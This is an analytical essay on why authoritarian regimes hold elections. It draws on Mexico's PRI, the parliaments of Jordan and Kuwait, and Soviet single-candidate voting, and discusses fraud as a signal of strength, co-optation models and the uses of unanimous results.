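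Some of the votes were fraudulent. According to Magaloni, fraud before 1982 was most common in the countryside, where the opposition often had no candidates. It seldom changed who won and mostly raised the PRI's share of the vote.

In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, Simpser (2013) finds that governments in many countries cheat blatantly in elections they could not have lost. He argues that they do this to look strong to officials, union leaders and business people as well as voters. People who believe the government will last are more likely to cooperate with it, so a larger margin of victory can help the government after the election.

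Magaloni disagrees with him on one point. She doubts that ballot stuffing alone could have convinced powerful members of the PRI, who presumably knew how the party got its votes and so would not have been impressed by a partly false result.

### How known fraud can persuade

Suppose observers think a ruler is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong ruler, with obedient officials and a working party machine, wins a landslide with probability 0.9. A weak ruler manages it with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a ruler who has just won a landslide is strong:

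(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If there is no landslide, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

Observers in this example don't have to believe that the election was honest, because the figures of 0.9 and 0.3 already include all the cheating that each kind of ruler can arrange. The landslide is persuasive because a weak ruler would find it harder to produce. If weak rulers could also produce one with probability 0.9, observers would still put the chance that the ruler was strong at 0.5 after seeing it.

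The example also shows a risk of relying on landslides. If the ruler wins by only an ordinary margin, observers will be fairly sure that the ruler is weak. A party that has taught people to expect 80% of the vote may be in trouble with 55%.

How much an election can change people's beliefs about a ruler's strength depends on what they believed beforehand. If observers already think there is a 95% chance that the ruler is strong, a landslide raises that estimate only to about 98%. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Andrew Little with a similar logic, in which rulers are most likely to hold competitive elections when they are neither very popular nor very unpopular. In *Are non-competitive elections good for citizens?*, Little extends the approach to elections whose winner everyone knows in advance, treating them purely as a public signal of the regime's strength.

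Gehlbach and colleagues also present a model in which the opposition sees that the ruler is cheating but doesn't know whether he needed to. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he is popular. A popular ruler wins anyway, while an unpopular one wins only if the cheating works, which happens 60% of the time. After a victory, the probability that he is unpopular is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A challenge succeeds only against an unpopular ruler, so the opposition stays at home if a challenge would use up resources worth 40% of the value of holding power. Cheating therefore raises the ruler's chance of survival from 50% to 80%.

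More effective cheating could leave the ruler worse off. If it worked 80% of the time, the probability that a winner was unpopular would be 0.4/0.9, or 44%, and the opposition would challenge him even after he won. Such a ruler might want election observers, because they would make his wins more believable by making fraud harder.

### What would stop a weak ruler from faking it?

Leventoğlu and colleagues raise this question about Simpser's theory. They distinguish a ruler's strength (the ability to coerce people) from popularity (how satisfied citizens are). A popular ruler can win without fraud. If fraud is supposed to show the ability to coerce, the theory has to explain why weak rulers don't commit it too. They add that governments usually try to hide fraud, which would be odd if its purpose were to impress people.

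One possible answer is the incentives of the officials who do the cheating. In work by Ashlea Rundlett and Milan Svolik, summarised by Gehlbach and colleagues, local officials are rewarded only if the ruler survives, so each risks cheating only if he expects the others to cheat too. Officials will therefore count honestly if they think the ruler is finished, but if they think he is safe, they may all cheat and produce a far larger margin than he needed. In a related model by Scott Gehlbach and Alberto Simpser, a big win also convinces the officials themselves that the ruler will be around to reward them, so they work harder for him.

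On this view, massive fraud is hard for a weak ruler because it takes thousands of willing people. Fraud that a few technicians can carry out on a central computer should be less convincing as a sign of the ruler's strength.

Egorov and Sonin (2021), in *Elections in Non-Democracies*, expect popular rulers to let real opponents run and to limit fraud. In their model, the ruler knows how popular he is but citizens do not, and a fair election lets a popular ruler show them. Citizens then decide whether to protest, and are more willing if they expect others to join. Fair elections are more likely in the model where protest is risky or difficult for ordinary people, presumably because a poor result is then less dangerous for the ruler. They are less likely where the regime represses rival elites heavily.

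Before 1982, the PRI mostly won without fraud in the towns, where opposition parties had people watching the ballot boxes, and inflated its vote count in the countryside.

Most of the direct evidence on whether fraud intimidates people comes from Russia, and it does not favour the theory. In *Do dictators signal strength with electoral fraud?*, Ananyev and Poyker compared regional manipulation in the 2011 parliamentary election with an opinion survey. They found more fraud where the regime was already popular, whereas one might expect more where opponents were numerous if the aim was to frighten them. Larger official margins also did not deter opposition. A defender of the theory could reply that the fraud was meant to intimidate the whole country, so the government would add votes wherever its officials were most obedient.

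Szakonyi and Reuter (2021), in *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support*, ran a survey experiment after Russia's 2016 elections. When they told respondents that a ruling-party candidate had committed fraud, support for the candidate fell, especially among the regime's strongest supporters. These supporters had been more likely to assume that elections were fair. Fraud may therefore impress insiders but drive away loyal voters, which would explain why governments hide it from the public even if they do not mind their officials knowing.

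### The election of 1988

A debt crisis in 1982 began a long period of economic stagnation in Mexico, and the PRI had less to give its supporters. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a PRI politician and the son of the former president, left the party and ran for president in 1988 at the head of an opposition coalition. On election night, the authorities announced that the new vote-counting computer system had failed. The official result gave the PRI's candidate, Carlos Salinas, 50.7% of the vote and Cárdenas 32.5%.

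In *The Fingerprints of Fraud*, Cantú (2019) trained a neural network, a kind of machine-learning program, to spot alterations in images of the vote-tally sheets. He found blatant changes on about a third of the country's sheets. These changes were more common at polling stations where the opposition was absent, and they followed a reform that had centralised the counting.

Magaloni considers the fraud beyond doubt, partly because the president at the time, Miguel de la Madrid, described it in his memoirs. She thinks there is too little evidence to tell whether Salinas would have lost without it. The PRI may have cheated to get above 50%. The newly elected members of Congress had to ratify the presidential result, and with a smaller share the party could not have comfortably ratified it on its own.

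The 1988 election supports Magaloni's account of the exit option. Cárdenas, one of the PRI's own politicians, used the election to mount the most serious challenge the party had faced, at a time when it was losing its ability to reward people. The election fits less well with the claim that landslides keep insiders loyal. Cárdenas left the party in 1987, even though de la Madrid had won more than 70% of the vote five years earlier.

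Simpser's theory that fraud is a show of strength fits the padded rural majorities of earlier decades better than it fits Mexico's best-known stolen election. In that election, the PRI blamed a computer failure and ended with barely half the vote. Fraud also became more common in Mexico as elections became more competitive, which suggests that the party increasingly cheated because it needed the votes.

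### The defeat of 2000

The PRI lost the presidency in 2000 to Vicente Fox of the National Action Party, and President Ernesto Zedillo, of the PRI, accepted the result. Magaloni points out that if fraud alone had kept the party in power, it is hard to see why it didn't steal this election as well.

Part of the answer is that stealing elections had become harder. After the 1997 congressional elections, Joseph Klesner argued in *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System* that the reforms completed in 1996, together with unfavourable political conditions, had made it possible to vote the PRI out. But the party had itself agreed to those reforms, which doesn't explain why it gave up the ability to steal elections when it might need it.

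Leventoğlu and colleagues interpret the defeat as showing that by 2000 the PRI was both unpopular and weak. In their model, a strong ruler who learns from an election that he is unpopular commits fraud, while a weak one hands over power because he could not survive the unrest. But the main sign of the PRI's weakness is that it handed over power, which is what they want to explain. They also contradict themselves about what Mexicans believed at the time, writing in one passage that people had come to see the PRI as strong but possibly unpopular, and in another that people still saw it as strong and popular. Their model predicts a peaceful handover only in the first case.

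Rotation, which had held the party together for decades, may also have made the concession easier. Zedillo had to decide whether to resist the result, but he had to leave office in 2000 whoever won, so he was not giving up his own job by admitting defeat. A president who hoped to rule for life would have had far more to lose.

### How unusual was Mexico?

Magaloni calls Mexico unique in using elections to replace even the president. In most other autocracies where one dominant party wins multiparty elections, the same leader stays in power for decades and elections distribute only the lower posts. In Zimbabwe, for example, Robert Mugabe's party won every parliamentary and presidential election from 1980 to 2005, and Mugabe led it throughout. Politicians under such a ruler can hope to become ministers or governors, but they are much less likely to get the top job by waiting for it.

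Mexico's rule also grew out of particular events. A revolution against a president who would not leave office and the murder of another who tried to return gave politicians an unusually clear limit to defend. Magaloni acknowledges that her theory explains why a ruler who has a credible party would keep it, but not how such parties arise. It therefore remains unclear whether another dictator could create the same trust by copying the PRI's statutes.

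The argument about careers seems to apply beyond Mexico. Magaloni compared how long different kinds of autocracy lasted between 1950 and 2000. About 95% of single-party regimes survived beyond ten years, as did nearly 75% of those with a dominant party and legal rivals, but fewer than 10% of military regimes did. Part of this gap comes from her classification. She counts a regime as military if a serving officer heads it, even if it has a party, so some regimes whose parties never gained control of appointments do not lower the survival rate for party regimes. Rulers who built strong parties may also have been more secure to begin with.

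These figures also suggest that allowing rival parties makes a regime less secure. Regimes that let other parties compete were more fragile than those that banned them, and about 1.9% of them became democracies in any given year, compared with 0.7% of single-party regimes. Magaloni had predicted the greater fragility because unhappy insiders can leave for a legal opposition party. A ruler who already controls a strong party therefore has a reason to keep it and ban the others.

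## Jordan and Kuwait: letting opponents into parliament, and closing it

Mexico's ruling party mainly had to keep its own ambitious politicians from leaving. The hereditary rulers of Jordan and Kuwait also had to deal with people outside the regime, such as Islamists and wealthy merchants. Both monarchies let some of these people into elected parliaments, and both have closed those parliaments when it suited them.

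### The theory of co-optation

*Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (Gandhi and Przeworski, 2007) describes two lines of defence for a ruler. The first is a small body, such as a family council, a junta or a politburo, which the ruler relies on against rivals inside the regime. The second is a legislature, which the ruler may need against the rest of society. The first line can fail. In 1992 the emir of Qatar put his sons in charge of defence, finance and the interior, and in 1995 one of his sons overthrew him while he was on holiday in Switzerland.

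Rulers have reason to offer outsiders something, because outsiders might rebel and because rulers may need them to work, invest and lend. A ruler who lives on mineral exports needs less of this cooperation than one who depends on bankers for loans and peasants for food.

The ruler can offer opponents money and privileges, or can change policy. The ruler can pay them directly, but a change of policy has to become law. Gandhi and Przeworski think that negotiating one requires a forum where the ruler controls who gets in and the two sides can bargain without much public scrutiny.

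Gandhi and Przeworski (2006) turned this into a formal model. A ruler and an opposition want different policies. The ruler offers a mix of policy concessions and money, and the opposition accepts it or rebels. Rebelling is more attractive when it is likely to succeed and when losing would be bearable.

The model has three possible outcomes, which Gandhi calls cooperation, co-optation and turmoil. In cooperation, a revolt is so unpromising that the ruler makes only concessions that he recoups through the extra work and investment they encourage. In co-optation, the ruler has to offer more than that to prevent a revolt. In turmoil, the ruler will not offer enough, and the opposition rebels.

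Take a simplified example with invented numbers. A small policy concession is worth 3 to the opponents and loses the ruler 1, while a large one is worth 7 and loses the ruler 6. If the ruler depends on taxes and loans, a more contented public also brings in extra revenue, worth 2 after a small concession and 4 after a large one. A ruler with oil gets no extra revenue. Among the offers worth at least as much to the opponents as rebelling, the ruler picks the one that leaves the ruler best off.

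| | Rebelling is worth 0 to the opponents | Rebelling is worth 10 to the opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler depends on taxes and loans | Small concession, no money | Large concession and 3 in money |
| Ruler has oil | Nothing | Small concession and 7 in money |

When rebelling is worth 10, the small concession plus a payment of 7 costs the ruler who needs taxes a net 1 + 7 − 2 = 6. The large concession plus a payment of 3 costs 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, so the large concession is cheaper. For the ruler with oil, the same two offers cost 1 + 7 = 8 and 6 + 3 = 9, so the small concession is cheaper.

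The table has the same pattern as the model's main results. Rulers who need more cooperation make more policy concessions and hand out less money, while those facing a greater threat of revolt give more policy concessions and more money. If policy concessions need a legislature, a ruler with plenty of oil and weak opponents should have the least use for a legislature.

Gandhi and Przeworski tested the theory on dictatorships from 1946 to 1996 and found that mineral exporters did tend to allow fewer parties in the legislature. Monarchs had a legislature in 59% of their years in power, compared with 92.5% for civilian rulers. Gandhi and Przeworski expected a gap, because a monarch already has a family and a court to help run the country, while a civilian ruler has to build an organisation.

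### Jordan's price riots and the election of 1989

By the late 1980s Jordan could not pay its debts. In April 1989 the government raised the price of fuel and other goods under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, and riots broke out in the southern town of Ma'an and spread to other towns. The riots alarmed the monarchy because the people of these towns were East Bankers, families from east of the River Jordan who filled the army and the civil service. King Hussein replaced his prime minister and called a general election, the first since 1967.

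Parties were still illegal, so candidates ran as individuals. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that had long operated legally in Jordan, won 22 of the 80 seats that November, and independent Islamists won about a dozen more. In January 1991 the king gave the Brotherhood five ministries, including education, and it held them for about six months. Gandhi and Przeworski use Hussein's dealings with the Brotherhood as an example of their theory, because he offered the movement influence over education and social policy in return for cooperation.

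The order of events fits the theory, since the concession followed a threat. But the Brotherhood had not organised the riots, and the people of Ma'an were angry about prices and corruption, not the content of schoolbooks. The rioters frightened Hussein, but he gave ministries to the Brotherhood. The model cannot represent this because it has only one opposition.

The king soon made it harder for Islamists to win seats. Under the old rules, voters had as many votes as their district had seats, so they could support both a relative and an Islamist. From 1993 they had only one vote, and many gave it to the relative. The Islamic Action Front, a party founded by members of the Brotherhood, won 16 seats that year. Gandhi and Przeworski write that "legalized opposition becomes domesticated opposition," and the Front's response to the 1994 peace treaty with Israel is roughly what they mean. Its deputies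 voted against the treaty and lost, but they did not take up arms over it.

### What Jordanians want from a deputy

Most Jordanian deputies are not Islamists, and most voters do not choose them for their policies. In *Jordan Votes*, Ellen Lust (who earlier published as Lust-Okar) found that citizens thought candidates might get them access to state resources but did not expect them to solve the country's problems. They voted by social ties because they believed someone from their own network would treat them better.

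Other observers describe similar campaigns. The Stimson Center's *It's What Happens After the Elections That Really Matters* describes an election in which candidates promised to get their districts a fair share of public jobs and services. International IDEA's *What Pandemic*, on the 2020 election, also found deputies campaigning on services.

This does not fit well with a theory in which legislatures exist to work out policy. It also raises the question of why a king would need a parliament to hand out jobs and money if he can do it directly. Gandhi and Lust-Okar suggest that local notables may accept an election as a fair way of dividing favours, since winning depends on their own efforts to persuade or buy voters. The ruler also ends up with the more popular notables on his side. Voters are willing to replace a sitting deputy if the new one is also close to the people in power, so a disappointed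 voter may blame the deputy rather than the king.

Lust reports that the government used electoral rules and illegal methods to shift seats towards its core supporters. East Bankers won most of the seats, although most citizens are not East Bankers. To that extent, Jordan's parliament uses favours to reward people who already support the monarchy, rather than to win over its opponents.

Some Jordanians vote against their material interest. Robbins used a post-election survey in *What Leads Voters to Support the Opposition under Authoritarianism* and found that discontent, social and economic status, and personal connections helped explain who voted for the opposition.

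### The 2024 election and the ban on the Brotherhood

Opponents can also refuse to take part. In Jensen's collection, Courtenay Conrad writes that powerful groups often stay out of the legislature and win more valuable concessions that way, though they also suffer more repression. The Islamic Action Front boycotted the elections of 1997, 2010 and 2013, partly over the single-vote system. It returned in 2016, after the government had dropped it.

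A further reform reserved 41 of the 138 seats for national party lists. In September 2024, with the war in Gaza dominating the campaign, the Front won 31 seats, more than any other party. That was 22.5% of the chamber, below the Brotherhood's 27.5% in 1989.

In April 2025 the authorities said they had arrested 16 people for making rockets and drones. They linked the suspects to the Brotherhood, which denied involvement. About a week later the government banned the Brotherhood and ordered its property seized. Police searched the Front's offices, but the ban did not dissolve the party, and its deputies kept their seats. In January 2026 the United States designated the Jordanian Brotherhood a terrorist organisation.

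Gandhi and Lust-Okar describe how rulers divide their opponents by letting some compete and keeping others out, which gives those inside something to lose. In Jordan the government divided a single movement this way. It let the movement's deputies stay in parliament, where it could watch them, but made membership of the organisation behind them a crime.

### Why Kuwait had an assembly

In the early twentieth century Kuwait was a port that depended on trade and pearl diving. The Sabah family ruled it, but the merchants supplied much of the money. In 1910 several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler had to coax them back. *Three Illustrative Cases* (Gandhi 2009) argues that the emir's dependence on the merchants forced him into a series of concessions that ended with a parliament in 1938. He closed it within months. Once oil revenue arrived, his successors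 no longer needed the merchants' taxes and stopped making concessions to them.

So far this is what the theory predicts. But Kuwait was already rich from oil in 1962, when Emir Abdullah al-Salim approved a constitution with an elected assembly of 50 members. In 1961, within days of Kuwait's independence, Iraq had claimed the whole country, and Britain had sent troops to defend it. The emir therefore had reasons unrelated to taxes for wanting his citizens' loyalty.

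Deputies in Kuwait's assembly could reject laws, question ministers in public and vote individual ministers out of office. In 2006, at the cabinet's request, they voted to remove an emir who was too ill to take his oath. They could not remove a healthy emir for governing in ways they disliked.

### Three closures

The emir first suspended the assembly in 1976. Deputies had pushed the government into demanding tougher terms from the foreign oil companies and kept attacking ministers, and he accused them of holding up legislation. The civil war in Lebanon also made open political quarrels look dangerous. A new emir, Jaber al-Ahmad, allowed elections in 1981. The revolution in Iran and the start of the Iran–Iraq War had given the ruling family new reasons to seek public support. Before the vote, the government redrew the electoral districts to its advantage.

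The emir suspended the assembly for the second time in 1986, when oil prices had collapsed and the Iran–Iraq War was close to the border. Deputies had forced out the justice minister, a member of the ruling family, over the aftermath of a stock-market crash, and wanted to question other ministers. Kuwaitis held large gatherings in 1989 and 1990 to demand the assembly's return, but the emir offered only a weaker council. After Iraq invaded, the exiled ruling family met opposition leaders in Saudi Arabia in October 1990 and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in 1992.

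The third closure followed years of deadlock. Kuwait held four parliamentary elections between December 2020 and April 2024. On 10 May 2024, before the newest assembly had met, Emir Mishal dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He complained that deputies had abused their right to question ministers and had interfered in his choice of crown prince. The government has since made laws by decree, including one in 2025 that allowed new public borrowing, which deputies had blocked for years.

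By September 2026, Kuwait's highest appeal court had also sentenced many deputies to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). A lower court had earlier imposed suspended sentences and fines.

The government still seems to be planning for some kind of elected body, since it is setting rules on who may vote. A decree issued in August 2026 bars naturalised citizens from voting or standing for a parliamentary body, as Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reported. The same changes widened the grounds for taking away citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026).

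### Buying votes in the assembly

While the assembly was open, the government needed deputies' votes, and voting records partly show how it won them. *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes* (Tavana and York, 2025) uses more than 150,000 individual votes on over 3,000 laws passed between 1963 and 2016. Kuwaiti ministers sit and vote in the assembly, so the researchers could identify the government's position on each law and count how often deputies voted with it.

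Elected deputies voted against the ministers 10% of the time. The true level of resistance was probably higher, because the data include only laws that passed and not bills that deputies defeated.

Tavana and York found that when oil revenue rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, deputies' cooperation rose by about 2 percentage points. Appointing one member of an ideological group to the cabinet had a similar effect on that group's deputies. The government chose such ministers roughly in proportion to each group's strength in the assembly, although no law required this.

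The effects are modest, but they are better evidence of co-optation than Gandhi and Przeworski had. Gandhi and Przeworski treated the mere presence of parties in a legislature as a sign of co-optation, while Tavana and York could observe whether deputies changed their behaviour after the government offered their group something.

The study shows how a ruler manages an assembly, but it cannot explain why he would want one. The emir had to buy votes only because the assembly could reject his bills.

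### Does oil make a parliament unnecessary?

Kuwait's emirs had both oil wealth and a parliament for most of the years from 1963 to 2024. Oil money reduced their need for a parliament, but it also made deputies easier to win over. Tavana and York's findings suggest this is one reason the emirs could tolerate having one.

The closures and reopenings do not follow oil income either. The emirs closed the assembly in 1976, after oil prices had roughly quadrupled, and again in 1986, after prices had crashed. The 2024 closure came when the state could draw on one of the world's largest investment funds. The assembly returned in 1981, when oil prices were near a record high, and in 1992, when the country was still paying for the damage of the Iraqi occupation.

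Danger from neighbouring countries explains the openings better. The assembly was created in 1962 and restored in 1981 and 1992, each time after a crisis involving Iraq or Iran. But the emir closed it in 1986 while Iranian troops were occupying Iraqi territory just across the water, so outside danger does not always lead a ruler to share power.

History may matter too. Gandhi and Przeworski found that rulers who inherited parties from a predecessor tended to allow more of them, presumably because banning an existing organisation is harder than preventing a new one. Kuwait never legalised parties, but its deputies had voting blocs, loyal constituents and decades of experience. In *Autocrats Can't Always Get What They Want*, Schaaf, Anabtawi and colleagues compare seven countries, including Kuwait, and argue that institutions gain independence from rulers when they have supporters in society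 and a cohesive internal organisation.

Qatar, which depends on natural gas, had no such history. Under its constitution, citizens were to elect 30 of the 45 members of the Shura Council, an advisory body with some lawmaking powers, but the government did not hold the first election until October 2021. The rules excluded many members of one large tribe, who protested. In October 2024 Emir Tamim proposed appointing all the members again, arguing that the contest had set families and tribes against one another. One election had not created a group of deputies who could resist, and about 90% of voters approved the change in a referendum that November.

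Qatar fits the simple view of oil much better than Kuwait. But with so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of wealth from that of having had a parliament for sixty years.

### Why should a concession need a parliament?

Boix and Svolik object that co-optation theory never explains why a ruler needs an institution to make concessions, when he could give opponents the same jobs and policies without one. The 2006 model does not settle this, because it assumes that policy concessions require legislatures and parties. Magaloni similarly objects that theories of this kind make sharing power look too easy, because they don't explain what stops the ruler from ignoring an opponent once he has taken his seat.

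Kuwait supports part of the objection, because it shows that a ruler can turn a policy into law without a parliament. In August 2026 its cabinet approved draft decrees on the courts and on nationality at a single meeting (Arab Times, *Kuwait Cabinet Approves Major Judicial, Economic Court and Nationality Law Reforms*, 2026).

Gandhi and Przeworski could answer that a ruler can easily issue a law, but first has to find out what opponents would accept, and the opponents need a way to say so without seeming to rebel. This is plausible for Hussein and the Brotherhood, though a private meeting at the palace might have worked just as well.

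A stronger reply relies on the commitment problem. Paine describes an opposition that can threaten violence only occasionally. The ruler would rather buy it off with higher public wages or subsidies, but these may be easier to take back later than seats in a legislature. In 1989 Hussein could have only lowered prices, but the rioters would have known that he could raise them again after the riots ended.

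Jordan's parliament did little to prevent unrest in August 1996. The government sharply raised the price of bread although many deputies objected, and riots broke out in the south again.

Paine points out that giving opponents a lasting share of power also makes them more dangerous. Kuwaiti deputies used their share to bring down ministers and block borrowing, which gave the emirs a reason to close the assembly. The constitution requires an election within two months of a dissolution, and the old assembly is supposed to return if none is held, but the emirs suspended that rule when they closed the assembly.

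Kuwait still has its constitution. In November 2026, the newspaper Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) marked the constitution's 64th anniversary and called it a social contract between the ruler and the people. Five months earlier, the Constitutional Court had left in force a law suspending the assembly's internal rules, according to Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026).

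## Elections with one candidate in the Soviet bloc and North Korea

Kuwait's emirs closed their assembly because voters kept electing deputies who obstructed the government. Soviet leaders avoided this problem by putting only one name on the ballot for each seat. Such an election cannot bring opponents into parliament, so it gives the ruler little chance to co-opt them. In *Non-Competitive Elections in 20th Century Dictatorships*, the introduction to a volume of historical essays, Jessen and Richter ask why regimes so opposed to liberal democracy imitated one of its main features.

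### How a Soviet election ran

Soviet citizens voted for local councils, called soviets, and from 1937 for the Supreme Soviet, the national parliament. Party committees chose the candidates, and meetings at factories and collective farms then nominated them. Party members and non-members stood together as a single "bloc".

Each canvasser looked after a number of households. They checked the voter list, talked about party policy, heard complaints and, on election day, fetched anyone who had not yet voted. Jessen and Richter report that about 15% of the population campaigned in Soviet elections in the 1960s. Polling stations had buffets and play areas, and organisers in Moscow put on thousands of shows and concerts for voters.

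The ballot paper carried an instruction to leave one name and cross out the rest, although it listed only one name. Voters who approved of the candidate could fold the paper and put it straight into the box. Those who wanted to cross out the name normally went to a booth, so officials and neighbours who saw them go could guess why, even though the mark itself was secret.

A candidate needed more than half the votes, so even an unopposed candidate could lose. This happened now and then in small village districts, but the bloc won every seat in the Supreme Soviet until the late 1980s.

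For the first Supreme Soviet election, on 12 December 1937, the government reported that turnout was 96.8% and that its candidates for one of the two chambers won 98.6% of the vote. Even by these figures, about three million people stayed away and more than a million rejected the candidate or spoiled their ballots. After the war, reported turnout and support rose above 99%. Sablin notes in *A socialist parliament* that electoral commissions had instructions to reach 100% turnout. Until the mid-1950s, even suggesting a vote against the candidate could count as an anti-Soviet crime.

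### The contest planned for 1937

Soviet leaders had at first expected several candidates for each seat. The constitution of 1936 introduced direct elections by secret ballot. It also restored the vote to priests and to kulaks, the better-off peasants whose land the government had seized. In March 1936 Stalin told Roy Howard, an American newspaperman, that hundreds of civic organisations, as well as the party, could nominate candidates.

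The leaders also discussed contested elections among themselves. At a Central Committee meeting in February 1937, Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief in Leningrad, told his colleagues to prepare for "hostile candidates". When another speaker claimed that the people had unlimited trust in the party, Stalin said that the trust had limits. In June, the committee was still planning for contested elections.

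Local officials had good reason to dislike the plan, because they might lose their jobs. In *State and Society under Stalin* (1991), Getty finds that they delayed preparations and played on the leadership's fears by warning that enemies might win seats. These warnings had some basis. Grigorii Gorbunov, a Ukrainian peasant, had announced that he and others were organising their own party, since the constitution appeared to allow it.

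It is hard to tell from the archives how much opposition there was. Lomb (2017), in *Stalin's Constitution*, studied the files of the Kirov region, north-east of Moscow. The central authorities had asked officials there to report what class enemies were doing, and the officials sent the same handful of stories again and again. Lomb concludes that such incidents were rare in the region, but the reports still seemed to confirm the fear that had led the central authorities to ask for them.

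Mass arrests began in July 1937. In August a commission started selecting candidates, and in October the Central Committee ordered other organisations to nominate jointly with the party so that rival candidates would not split the vote. Sablin reports that there was no formal decision to abandon contested elections, though Soviet histories cited by Getty date the change to October.

Getty believes that Stalin took the plan seriously but dropped it because of reports of opposition. The warnings at closed meetings support this, since there would have been little need for them if the plan were meant only to impress foreigners. But Stalin may also have wanted to frighten regional bosses with the threat of an election, and may never have intended to let an outsider win. Lomb could not establish what changed the leaders' minds. The files show what officials told Stalin, but not how much of it he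 believed.

### Testing the party machine

One proposed purpose of these elections was to make the party's local organisations practise carrying out orders. Moscow could not rely on them to obey. Getty describes a report that the regional government in Smolensk had ignored a routine request for two years, despite eleven reminders.

The leaders already knew who would win an election, but they could still learn from it how well their officials did their jobs. The date was fixed, so a district that failed to open its polling stations could not easily hide it. During the 1937 Soviet campaign, the Central Committee criticised local organisers for weak campaigning, and some districts had trouble getting enough paper.

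Rulers learned less from the results, because officials whose careers depended on high turnout had a reason to report it whether or not people voted. Some canvassers cast ballots for voters who had stayed at home. A report of 99% turnout might mean that the local party was well organised, or only that its officials had reported the figure expected of them.

### Taking part, and staying away

Zaslavsky and Brym (1978), in *The functions of elections in the USSR*, drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés. They argued that citizens who voted in an obvious sham showed that they accepted it and would do nothing about it. They did not think elections made people believe in the regime. Their view would explain why the party put so much effort into turnout when it must have known that many voters were cynical.

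The historian Serhy Yekelchyk, whose work Sablin summarises, gives more weight to the campaign than to the vote. He argues that the campaign strengthened the Soviet community by making participation a shared duty, and that it brought official ideology into everyday conversation. Both accounts may be right about different voters. Some Russians remember dressing up for election day, and by the late 1980s many polling stations sold food that was hard to find in shops. High turnout alone does not show whether people voted out of loyalty, out of fear or because they wanted to buy scarce food.

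Davies (2010) observes in *The Constitution and elections* that officials also could not fully control how people interpreted the campaign. In the Kirov region, some peasants outside the collective farms refused to pay extra taxes because the new constitution promised equal rights. Others complained that a ballot with one candidate broke the government's own election rules.

Near-universal voting also made abstainers easy to find. If 99% of a precinct's 2,000 voters turned out, the police or the party had only 20 people to look into. But the list of absentees was incomplete. A voter who wanted to avoid the election quietly could get a certificate to vote elsewhere and then not use it, and a canvasser who cast a ballot for an absent neighbour removed that neighbour from the list.

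### Complaints on ballots and at the door

Some voters wrote on their ballots. In the Kirov region in 1937, one wrote "I vote for Jesus Christ", and another asked for Trotsky and Alexander Kerensky, whose government the Bolsheviks had overthrown in 1917.

Officials read these remarks and passed them on. The Wilson Center's *Elections* reproduces a top-secret report on the March 1967 vote in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. The regional party committee told its superiors that the overwhelming majority of the remarks were patriotic, but it also copied out hostile ones, usually with the precinct number. One voter asked, "When are you going to stop playing at democracy?" and another asked America to bomb the Soviet Union.

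The remarks people wrote on ballots gave the party some honest opinions, since the ballots carried no names. The party could not tell from the remarks how common these opinions were, because most people who shared them would not have risked writing them down. According to the Wilson Center, the leaders in Moscow barely noticed the remarks. The report shows that local officials collected complaints at elections, but it is not evidence that Soviet leaders held elections for that purpose.

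Voters could also bargain with the canvasser, who needed their votes to meet the turnout target. In the Soviet Union and East Germany, some people threatened not to vote until the authorities repaired a roof or found the family a better flat. The government could grant such requests without changing any policy. Between elections, deputies and the Supreme Soviet's standing committee, the Presidium, received many petitions and forwarded them to the relevant officials. The government learned about hardship this way and could help some of the people who wrote.

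### Seats for model workers

A document from the 1937 commission shows how the party planned to fill the parliament's 1,235 seats. It set aside 300 for Stakhanovites, workers who had greatly exceeded their production targets, and 500 for outstanding collective farmers and farm managers. Together, these groups were to have about 65% of the seats. Central, regional and district officials were to have 225.

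A seat honoured a worker and held them up as an example to others. It gave them little power, since sessions lasted only a few days and deputies unanimously approved whatever the leadership submitted. The party could have rewarded workers with medals alone, and often did. But a parliament full of workers, farmers, women and members of national minorities also supported the party's claim that the revolution had brought these groups into government. In October 1937, however, Stalin rejected the view that more workers would always make a better Supreme Soviet and said that it also needed experienced politicians.

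### Claiming the people's consent abroad

Stalin expected the new constitution to help foreign communists campaign against fascism, and the Politburo had it translated into German, English and French. The day before the 1937 vote, he told an audience in Moscow that the world had never seen such free elections. A state publisher soon issued the speech in English as *Speech Delivered by Comrade J. Stalin* (1937).

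Other propaganda cited real injustices abroad. An illustrated album showed Wayland Rudd, a Black American actor who had moved to the Soviet Union, voting. The text beside the picture stated that more than two million Black people in the American South could not vote because the authorities classed them as illiterate.

This persuaded some foreigners. The British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb wrote in 1937 that, judged by its constitution, the Soviet Union was the world's "most inclusive and equalised democracy". But most academic writing in English criticised the Supreme Soviet.

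The Soviet government also used elections to justify taking territory. After its army occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, each country held an election with one approved list, and the new assemblies asked to join the Soviet Union. The purpose here is fairly clear, because the Soviet government needed someone who could claim to speak for these countries. But the United States never recognised the annexation.

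None of this explains why every later Soviet leader kept the elections. Stalin's successors inherited them, along with the officials who ran them, and abolishing them would have meant admitting that they had been a pretence. Habit may therefore partly explain why the elections survived, but there is little written evidence of it.

### Why unanimity can protect an unpopular government

Suppose 30% of a town's residents want the government gone, and each of them would protest if they were sure that at least 20% of residents agreed. There are enough of them to protest, but they don't know it because they hide their opinions from one another. If officials would announce 99.9% support whether actual opposition was 5% or 30%, the election result gives these residents no reason to think that many others agree with them.

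Mexico's landslides impressed people because a weak ruling party would have struggled to produce them, but a Soviet result could discourage opponents even if nobody believed the figure, because it gave them no information. Opponents did learn something from the turnout, since each could see the neighbours going obediently to vote.

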